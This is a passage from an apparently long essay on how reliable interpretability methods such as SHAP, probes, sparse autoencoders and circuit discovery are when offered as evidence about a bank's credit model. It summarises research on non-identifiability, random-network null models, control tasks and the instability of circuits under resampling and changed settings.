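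Banks don't design their models to defeat SHAP, so typical cases matter too. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a family of simple curves, ax^n − x with a drawn from a bell curve, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope in 25 to 50 per cent of models, given a suitable baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions showed which way an input moved the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the case did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The networks were small, so these results are a reason for caution about explanations of a bank's model, but they don't establish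 an error rate for them.

The attribution for the refused applicant's inquiries did predict the effect of correcting them. This is because inquiries add to that score independently of the other inputs, and the correction moves them to the reference applicant's value. An expert who knows both facts can rely on the attribution, but must learn them from a source other than the attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then testing it directly on the model. To find out whether the output depends on an input, the analyst tries random values within the range of interest and reports a dependence if any of them changes the output by more than a set amount. This test never reports a false dependence, because it reports one only after observing the change. It can miss a real one, but less often with more trials. Their example has ten inputs and a limit on how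 steeply the output can change, and the analyst looks for output changes of more than 1 per cent when the inputs move by 5 per cent. About 20,000 runs of the model detect a real dependence more than 90 per cent of the time. By their formula, a single input needs only five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits a dispute about one field on a form much better than one about every pixel in a scan.

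### Correlated inputs and claims about the world

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair in order. If income and rent carry almost the same information, for example, two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying on income and the other on rent. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two models, so it can't be stable. The only way to keep a ranking both faithful and stable is to leave income and rent unranked relative to each other. This limit matters little in a lawsuit about one particular model, whose reliance on income is a fact about that model, but it matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to conclude that income predicts default better than rent does.

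Attribution methods can also credit an input that has no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose that only overspending causes default, and that a bank records each customer's total spending, which is higher where local prices are higher. A good model will subtract the effect of local prices from total spending. Because the model uses local prices, an attribution method gives them a score, even though they do not predict default. *Explainable AI needs formalization* cites proofs that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other methods do this. The score is defensible as a description of the model, but it is not evidence that people in expensive areas default more or less often.

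### When several explanations fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* provides a framework that covers circuits and probes as well as attributions. The analyst chooses a set of questions about the model, with a weight for each (the query distribution), a class of admissible explanations, such as all possible circuits, and a discrepancy measure D for how wrong an answer is. The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

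L(e) = average over questions q of D(the model's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. If several incompatible explanations share the lowest risk, the task is non-identifiable, and a method that returns one of them does so arbitrarily.

The paper works this out for a network with an "or" inside it. An input X is on in, say, half of all cases. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is on if either unit is on. The four admissible explanations are the circuits containing A alone, B alone, both units, and neither. The analyst tests a circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. The first three circuits pass perfectly. The empty circuit fails, with a risk of 0.5, because it is wrong whenever X is on.

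Forcing one unit on while X is off distinguishes the remaining circuits. If the analyst forces A on, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0 because it does not include A. Forcing B on rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts the network's output correctly in every case.

This network is overdetermined, meaning that the network itself contains more than one mechanism sufficient for the behaviour. Overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, such as circuit discovery, and the main remedy is to ask more varied questions. Probes, attributions and sparse autoencoders are affected more by underspecification, in which the observations place too few constraints on the explanation. For example, two probes might predict applicants' sex equally well on the bank's records, one from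 traces of their names and the other from traces of their occupations, but disagree about new applicants. The main remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example by limiting how complex a probe may be.

### Counting the rivals

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and calculated "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried removing every possible set of units and connections, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". Each circuit allowed 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in all.

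They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for places in the network that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. A place counted as a perfect match only if copying its internal values from one run into another always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms, excluding networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the count, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone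 contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in a different set of units as a rival explanation, so these totals do not measure how much the explanations disagree. Counting this way is reasonable if an expert will testify that a particular component caused an output. The difference in units matters less if the expert only needs to say which algorithm the network follows, but even that can be in doubt, since two different algorithms both fitted perfectly.

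Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, exhaustively searched small groups of neurons in three language models with one to two billion parameters, since nobody can search a whole large model this way. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Simba's enemy, the villain Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the first step alone, which in most cases made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. For 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third, two subsets with no neurons in common each had this effect. Groups outside the 12 chosen neurons may work too, but the search didn't cover them. Showing that a group of neurons changes the answer therefore establishes that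 the group matters, but doesn't rule out other groups that could also change it.

### A successful intervention on an unused route

Interventions can also point to a part of the network that plays no role in its normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three internal units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. Only the third unit contributes to this output. The first has no effect on it, and the second would affect it if it were not always zero.

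An input of 1 gives the units (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). An analyst who suspects that the first two units jointly carry the input can copy their sum from the second run into the first. The sum is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, and the standard procedure splits the difference of 4 equally, adding 2 to each unit. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This is the output the analyst would expect if the first two units carried the input, but the intervention produced it through a route that the network never uses.

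Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The test sentences mention Mary and John, then John hands something over, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. They searched one layer for a direction (a weighted combination of units) that carried the order of the two names. Copying along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Copying the entire layer increased the preference by 8 per cent, which suggests that the layer does not normally carry this information. A direction in the model's main channel between layers passed the same three checks, with reductions of 140.7, 127.5 and 123.6 per cent. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that on average the model came to prefer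 the wrong name.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the check to the third unit of the small network, which everybody agrees produces the output. Copying that unit moves the output from 1 to 5. After they remove the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, the output reaches only 1.8, so a correct explanation fails the check. They also note that the suspect direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so a large shift from one of them matters even if it seldom changes the answer.

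Wu and colleagues are right that this check can produce false alarms, and Makelov and colleagues say that the labels in the three-unit example depend partly on how one describes the units. The result for the whole GPT-2 layer is harder to dismiss. If replacing everything in a layer doesn't weaken the behaviour, an expert should not testify that the behaviour came from that layer, even if a carefully chosen intervention there can change it. The layer could still contain two routes that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect many layers to contain directions along which an intervention can change the behaviour.

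### Does an explanation have to be unique?

A realist holds that a network carries out one particular algorithm, whether or not our tests can detect it. The mathematics does not rule this out. The small "or" network has a complete and correct description, the circuit with both units, and we can identify it by asking better questions. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a realist needs identifiability more than anyone, since evidence that fits several algorithms cannot show which one the network carries out.

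Many rival circuits may be partial views of a single mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports this for language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Varying the inputs produced circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied the choices made in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. An expert therefore has to test whether one circuit can replace another before treating them as views of the same mechanism.

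Simplicity, which scientists often use to choose among theories that fit, does not identify the right circuit in the "or" network. The circuits with only A and only B are equally simple, and swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the units alike can favor one circuit over the other. A preference for small circuits also rules out the correct circuit, which contains both units. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that sparsity could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account.

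The pragmatic view is that an explanation need only be useful, for example for predicting what the model will do or helping engineers change it. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions but posit different underlying entities. Usefulness is enough when the claim is itself a prediction. If an expert testifies that correcting a record would lower the score by 3, any explanation that gets such predictions right will do. But usefulness is a poor standard for judging a claim that the model used an applicant's sex. Suppose two circuits both reproduce the model's refusal of an applicant, but only one runs through units that encode sex. If both predict refusals, that gives no reason to believe one over the other, and the expert should report both.

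### What more data can cure

The risk formula shows which of the four failures in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* a larger sample would fix.

| Failure | What has gone wrong | Does more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The average error in the sample differs from the true average | Yes |
| Misspecification | Even the best admissible explanation has a high risk | No, the analyst has to admit other kinds of explanation |
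| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations tie for the lowest risk | No, the analyst needs new kinds of question or a narrower class |
| Mismatch between estimand and claim | The questions tested are not the ones the claim is about | No, the analyst has to measure something else or change the claim |

A million more ordinary runs of the "or" network would leave the three circuits tied, because A and B always agree unless someone intervenes. A single run with A forced on and X off eliminates one of them. The paper proves a general version of this. If some admissible explanation is perfect on every question, adding questions never enlarges the set of perfect explanations and removing questions never shrinks it, so an analyst cannot make an answer unique by testing less. Narrowing the class of admissible explanations can make it unique, but that restriction is an assumption the analyst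 should disclose.

The intervention to try was obvious in the "or" network, but in a large model, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them. Méloux and colleagues used a demanding copying test and still found 159 perfect matches in a network with six hidden units. A high score on such a test is evidence against the explanations that failed it, but does not show how many others would have passed.

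## Tests on networks that contain nothing to find

To measure a false positive rate, an analyst needs cases in which the right answer is "nothing". An analyst can easily make such a case by filling a neural network with random weights, so that it has learned nothing. The analyst then runs the same analysis on it as on the real model and counts the findings. Statisticians use the term "null model" for a system known to lack what the analyst is looking for.

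In the best-known example, a brain-imaging study from 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested so many places separately that some matched by chance.

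*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged each layer's activations over the words of each sentence. They then computed the principal components, the main directions in which these averages varied, and checked whether each one correlated with the reviewer's opinion of the film. Some of these correlations passed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and a simple probe predicted the opinion better than guessing would, even though the untrained network could not have learned anything about films or opinions.

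### What a correction for many tests removes

With a 5 per cent threshold, a single test produces a false finding 5 per cent of the time when there is nothing to find. If an analyst tests 50 components in each of 12 layers of such a network, the expected number of false findings is 50 × 12 × 0.05 = 30. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting no false findings is 0.95 to the power of 600, which is less than one in a trillion. An expert who shows a court the three strongest of these 30 findings, and does not mention the other 597 tests, is presenting chance results as real ones, so the opposing lawyer should ask how many tests the expert ran.

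The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here each correlation would need a p-value below 0.05/600, or about 1 in 12,000, which keeps the chance of any false finding at 5 per cent or less. However, weak but real effects fail too. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, so a long list may still contain a few. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the correlations in the random BERT would probably not survive either correction.

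Neither correction eliminates the probe's positive result, because its accuracy can really be better than guessing. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and a word like "awful" reveals the reviewer's opinion. More data would only make the result more statistically significant. It is a mistake to compare the probe with guessing when the claim is about what the network has learned.

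### The randomisation test

A better comparison is with the same analysis on random networks. The analyst builds a number of null models, B, and scores the explanation found in each, for example by the accuracy of the probe. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

The probe on the bank's model predicted applicants' sex with 94 per cent accuracy. To test that result, the analyst could train the same kind of probe on 20 copies of the model with random weights. If none of these probes reaches 94 per cent, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three do, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the real model's score is not unusual.

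With B null models, the smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/(B + 1), so 20 null models are enough for one test at the 5 per cent level but not for several. An analyst who probes 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value no higher than 0.05/12, or 1/240, and therefore at least 239 null models. The p-value measures how unusual the score would be if the model were one of the random networks. It is not the method's error rate or the chance that the expert's claim is false.

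*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random versions. On parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers differed significantly. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160M. The model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at its input, accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. After passing through random layers, they still accounted for about 38 per cent, and the final layers of the trained model clearly exceeded that. Training had therefore added some geographic information to those layers, but comparing them only with guessing would have overstated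 the amount by including all the information already in the embeddings.

Random weights are only one possible null model, and others answer different questions.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a higher score on the real model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The model and its activations | The activations are related to the property |
| All weights random | The architecture and the inputs | Training contributed something |
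| Random layers with trained embeddings | The embeddings as well | The layers add to what the embeddings contain |
| Randomly rotated activations | The distances between activations | The finding depends on particular units |
| Partly trained model | Whatever it had learned by then | Later training contributed something |

Several of these controls take no more compute than one run of the model on the data, so compute is a poor excuse for leaving them out. But an expert has some freedom in choosing which ones to run. Shuffled labels are usually the easiest to beat, and beating them does not show that the model learned anything.

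### Saliency maps and random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) was an early and influential use of this design on image classifiers. It replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones in 17 steps, from the output back to the input, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals at each step. Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would alter the score, changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels, hardly changed even when the whole network was random.

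In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it did for a properly trained network. They liken such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. They add that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

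In the Integrated Gradients map for a picture of a bird, the outline remained visible after several steps of randomisation, because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, stopped matching the originals almost at once. A juror comparing the maps from before and after randomisation could easily think they showed the same explanation.

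Later work questioned how much the test shows. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the pictures used. When the pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Failing on one set of pictures therefore does not show that a method is unreliable on others. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises randomising from the output downwards. A pass is even weaker evidence than a failure, because a program that used the weights only to generate a meaningless pattern would also pass.

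### Control tasks for probes

With a probe there is a further suspect, because the probe itself can learn. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced a way to check for this. In a control task for parts of speech, the analyst gives each distinct word a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs. No linguistic knowledge helps with such labels, so a probe that learns them must be memorising words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

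selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If the bank's analyst assigns each occupation a random label and the probe learns those labels with 90 per cent accuracy, its 94 per cent accuracy on applicants' sex looks much less impressive. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy on parts of speech, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

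*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels, was misleading. Its probe, which works by prompting a language model, scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. In this task, each word's identity determines its label, and the activations contain that identity. A high score on random labels may therefore reflect the activations as much as the probe.

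Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' scores, but they could still depend on shortcuts that the controls don't cover.

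### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

People usually judge a sparse autoencoder by whether its features have sensible labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this standard on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on versions with random weights. A separate language model wrote a label for each of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the label to judge whether highlighted words had activated the feature.

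The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a version where each word received new random numbers each time it occurred. A network therefore seems to need only to treat the same word consistently to score above chance. In one network with entirely random weights, a feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it.

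The features did differ in the range of words they responded to. Those in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, at every depth. In the later layers of trained networks, some responded to many different words with a common meaning, and the labels still fitted. Heap and colleagues conclude that average label scores do not show this difference, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They also cite earlier studies in which trained networks did better than random ones, one on a single-layer language model and another on chess. A label score from the bank's model would be weak evidence that the model had learned a concept of missed payments, since the words "missed payments" in the file might be enough to produce the feature.

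Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness in the autoencoder and left the language model intact. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let them move only slightly from a random start, and trained the rest. On the measures people commonly use, the best of these restricted versions came close to ordinary autoencoders:

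| Measure | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from the best feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The second row is partly the multiple-comparisons problem again. One of the autoencoders had 73,728 features, enough that some will match almost any concept by chance.

These near-ties are less damning than they look, because the version that did best on labels and on changing facts could still learn a good deal. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which left up to 36 per cent of the direction's squared length free to change. When the directions could not move at all, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed what activates each feature, only about 30 per cent of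 features had label scores above 0.7. They present the results as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders as such.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Methods that intervene on a network have the same problem. In causal abstraction, the analyst starts with an algorithm and looks for places in a network that match its intermediate steps, as Méloux and colleagues did. The success rate is how often copying the values at such a place from one run to another has the effect expected from the algorithm. Because a step may be spread over many units, the analyst first trains an alignment map, a reversible function that gathers the step into a few new variables. The map is usually linear, much like a rotation.

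In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried more flexible maps, which are themselves neural networks. Their language task was again the one about Mary and John, and the proposed algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. On Pythia models with random weights, the success rate on new sentences reached 100 per cent. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most flexible map fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

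A random network preserves enough information about the sentence for a flexible map to work out the order of the names, so the map performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm can be fitted to any network that meets certain conditions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still produce every output, and that the network performs the task. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. One of the algorithms they tried on a small network never scored much above 50 per cent, which they put down to a map that was not flexible enough.

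An expert who relies on causal abstraction should therefore say what kind of map the analysis used and how well the same kind of map does on a random network. Linear maps have a better record on this test, but using one means assuming that the network stores information linearly, which may be false.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

For circuits, the natural null model is often another part of the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised five statistical tests and applied them to published circuits. Three of the tests are strict:

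- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the remaining network's performance is unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every connection matters more than a connection added at random.

Two circuits that engineers had built into networks passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained networks, one passed the independence and minimality tests, one passed only minimality, and two failed all three. The two that failed came from GPT-2 Small, the largest model in the study, and one of them was the well-known circuit for the Mary and John task. Removing about 20 per cent of that circuit's connections had little effect on how well it matched the model, and the same was true of removing about half the connections in the other circuit.

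The two remaining tests compare the circuit with random ones. In the test of sufficiency, the circuit has to match the full model better than at least 90 per cent of random circuits do, with 95 per cent confidence. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, so the circuit must beat at least 96 of them. Both GPT-2 circuits beat random circuits containing up to 90 per cent of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. In the last test, removing the circuit has to do more damage than removing a random one. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but one failed when they could come from anywhere in the model.

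It is therefore defensible to say that the GPT-2 circuits do much better than chance, but not that they are the mechanism. A circuit passes the strict tests for equivalence and independence when the data fail to show a discrepancy, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss a real discrepancy.

### Whether the structure in a random network is real

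Defenders of these methods can reply that a random network does contain something to find. Adebayo and colleagues themselves cite work in which untrained networks helped remove noise from pictures or fill in missing parts. Heap and colleagues show in small simulations that random layers can preserve, and perhaps sharpen, the sparse structure of their input. On this view, an autoencoder that finds a "Stark" feature has correctly described what the network does with its input, so it is unfair to call the feature a false positive.

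The reply is right about some claims. If the probe for applicants' sex scores 91 per cent on random versions of the bank's model and 94 per cent on the real one, the activations still encode sex. The applications contained that information, and almost any network would preserve it. The further claim that the bank's model learned to pick out sex fails, because its only support is the three-point difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about its part-of-speech results, where the layers that failed the test do contain the information, but much of it was already available in the embeddings. An expert has to choose a null model that suits the claim, and a claim about what information was available may need only shuffled labels.

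### What a clean result leaves open

These experiments cannot measure false negatives, because a method that always returned "nothing found" would pass every one of them. Random networks are also an easy test for false positives. In the dispute over whether income affected a refusal, the relevant null model is a trained one that weighs delinquencies and inquiries but ignores income. Random weights remove everything the model learned, including its use of factors correlated with income. Those factors are the most likely reason a method would wrongly identify income, so a method can find nothing in a thousand random networks and still make that mistake on the bank's model.

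## What happens when the same analysis is repeated or varied

An analyst who has explained the refusal can repeat the analysis and see whether the explanation changes. The second run may use a different sample of applications, reworded applications, another random seed or another setting. This check uses the model in dispute, unlike a test on a random network.

### Three measures of variation

The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular data used. Suppose the analyst has 1,000 past applications. A computer draws 1,000 applications from this set at random, returning each one before the next draw, so some appear several times and about 37 per cent do not appear at all. The analyst repeats the whole analysis on perhaps 100 sets drawn this way. If the explanation changes a lot from one set to the next, it would probably have changed with a different sample of applicants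 too.

When the result is a number, such as a component's importance, a common measure of spread is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. If a component's importance is 3 in half of the applications and 1 in the rest, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the coefficient is 0.5.

Researchers compare circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections, or edges, that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose two analyses of the bank's model each return a circuit of 20 edges, and 10 edges appear in both. There are 20 + 20 − 10 = 30 different edges in total, so the index is 10/30, or 0.33, even though each circuit contains half of the other's edges. With 17 shared edges, the index is 17/23, or 0.74. The circuits must share at least 18 edges for the index to pass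 0.8 (18/22, or 0.82).

### Resampling the data behind a circuit

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied these measures to circuit discovery. The method starts from an importance score for one edge and one input:

S = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

In the lending case, x is the application with the delinquency and x′ is the same application without it. M(x) and M(x′) are the values the edge carries when the model processes x and x′. Y is the model's risk score for x when the edge carries the stated value. S is therefore the change in the score when this one edge behaves as if there were no delinquency. The analyst averages S over many applications and builds the circuit from the edges with the largest averages, so the circuit is an estimate from a sample.

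The scores vary widely between inputs. Méloux and colleagues calculated them exactly in GPT-2 Small and found that the coefficient of variation was often close to 0.5. Exact calculation takes too long for larger models, so analysts usually estimate the scores with a faster method, edge attribution patching. With this method, the coefficient often exceeded 1.

An average can be reliable even when the inputs vary widely. With a coefficient of variation of 1 and 100 independent inputs, the standard error is a tenth of the average. But the analyst also uses a cut-off to decide which edges to keep, and a small change in the data can add or remove an edge whose average is close to that cut-off.

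The main experiments covered GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, one of them trained further to follow instructions. The tasks were the one about Mary and John, choosing a verb that agrees with a noun, and naming a later year than the one in the prompt. For each model and task, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples and searched for a circuit using each. They repeated the search with new datasets from the same source and with reworded prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

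| Task | Model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mary and John | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary and John | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Later year | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb | GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Verb | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
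| Verb | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The average for rewording leaves out the verb task. On the five rows that have all three figures, the bootstrap average is only 0.43.

Some of the unstable circuits were poor explanations in the first place. The study measured each circuit's error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. For the basic Llama model on the Mary and John task, the error was 66 per cent with bootstrap samples and 15 per cent with new datasets. Bootstrapping repeats some examples and leaves out others, which seems unlikely to cause such a large difference. The two conditions may therefore differ in another way, which makes the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 hard to interpret. GPT-2 Small is a fairer test on this task because its circuits had an error of only 11 per cent, and their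 average overlap was still no higher than 0.67.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the later-year task, one configuration for Llama Instruct gave a circuit of 28 edges with an error of 19 per cent. Méloux and colleagues then combined the scores by their median instead of their sum and took the replacement values from a contrasting prompt instead of an average. The new circuit had 10 edges and an error of 20 per cent, but its overlap with the first was 0.086, because the two shared only 3 edges. The difference in size explains part of this, since it limits the overlap to 10/28, or 0.36, but 7 of the 10 edges were also new. An expert who reports only the error would therefore not tell the court that another reasonable setting produces a largely different circuit.

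Circuits found under different settings still overlap far more than chance would predict. The researchers varied many settings at once for GPT-2 Small on the later-year task and obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and seven appeared in more than 70 per cent. Two random selections of 20 edges from this model would share about 0.01 edges on average. The method was clearly responding to something in the network, even though it did not settle on one circuit.

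Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations in the table, only GPT-2 Small on the verb task meets this threshold. They recommend that researchers report the index and the variation in the circuit's error, justify their settings and test others, and vary the strength of the intervention. When they disrupted GPT-2 Small's input with random noise, the circuits changed with the amount of noise.

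All the circuits in the study came from edge attribution patching and its variants, and all three tasks follow simple rules. The researchers expect other methods to have similar trouble, because they also average scores over a sample and then apply a cut-off, but the study did not test this. The researchers add that instability does not prove non-identifiability, since some of it may come from small samples or approximation error that better methods could reduce.

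For a claim about one edge, such as an expert's testimony that it carries the delinquency record to the score, the useful figure is how many of the 100 bootstrap circuits contain that edge, not the Jaccard index. The edge could appear in 98 of them even if the circuits otherwise differ a good deal.

### Changing how a circuit is tested

A circuit can also stay the same and receive a different mark. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the best-known circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small. The usual test ablates (disables) everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's preference for the right name remains:

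faithfulness = 100 × (preference with the rest ablated) / (preference in the full model)

The original study reported a score of 87 per cent after replacing the activation of each component outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contained other names. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the median score rose to well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Ablating at every word, rather than only at the positions specified in the circuit's description, lowered the scores. Some fell below zero, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

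Even the order of the arithmetic can change a circuit's faithfulness score. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's preference is 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit is 100 per cent faithful. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. The discoverers had used the first calculation, and the second gave their circuit substantially higher scores.

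Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the full model had almost no preference on those sentences. In a dispute about one refused application, the circuit's score on that application matters more than its average over thousands.

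Miller and colleagues argue that each kind of ablation requires the circuit to do a different task, and they do not conclude that one kind is right. Replacing activations with an average over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including the cue that a name should come next. Setting the activations to zero removes that cue, so the circuit has to include the parts that detect it. The choice of ablation, like the choice of reference applicant for SHAP, determines what the explanation has to account for.

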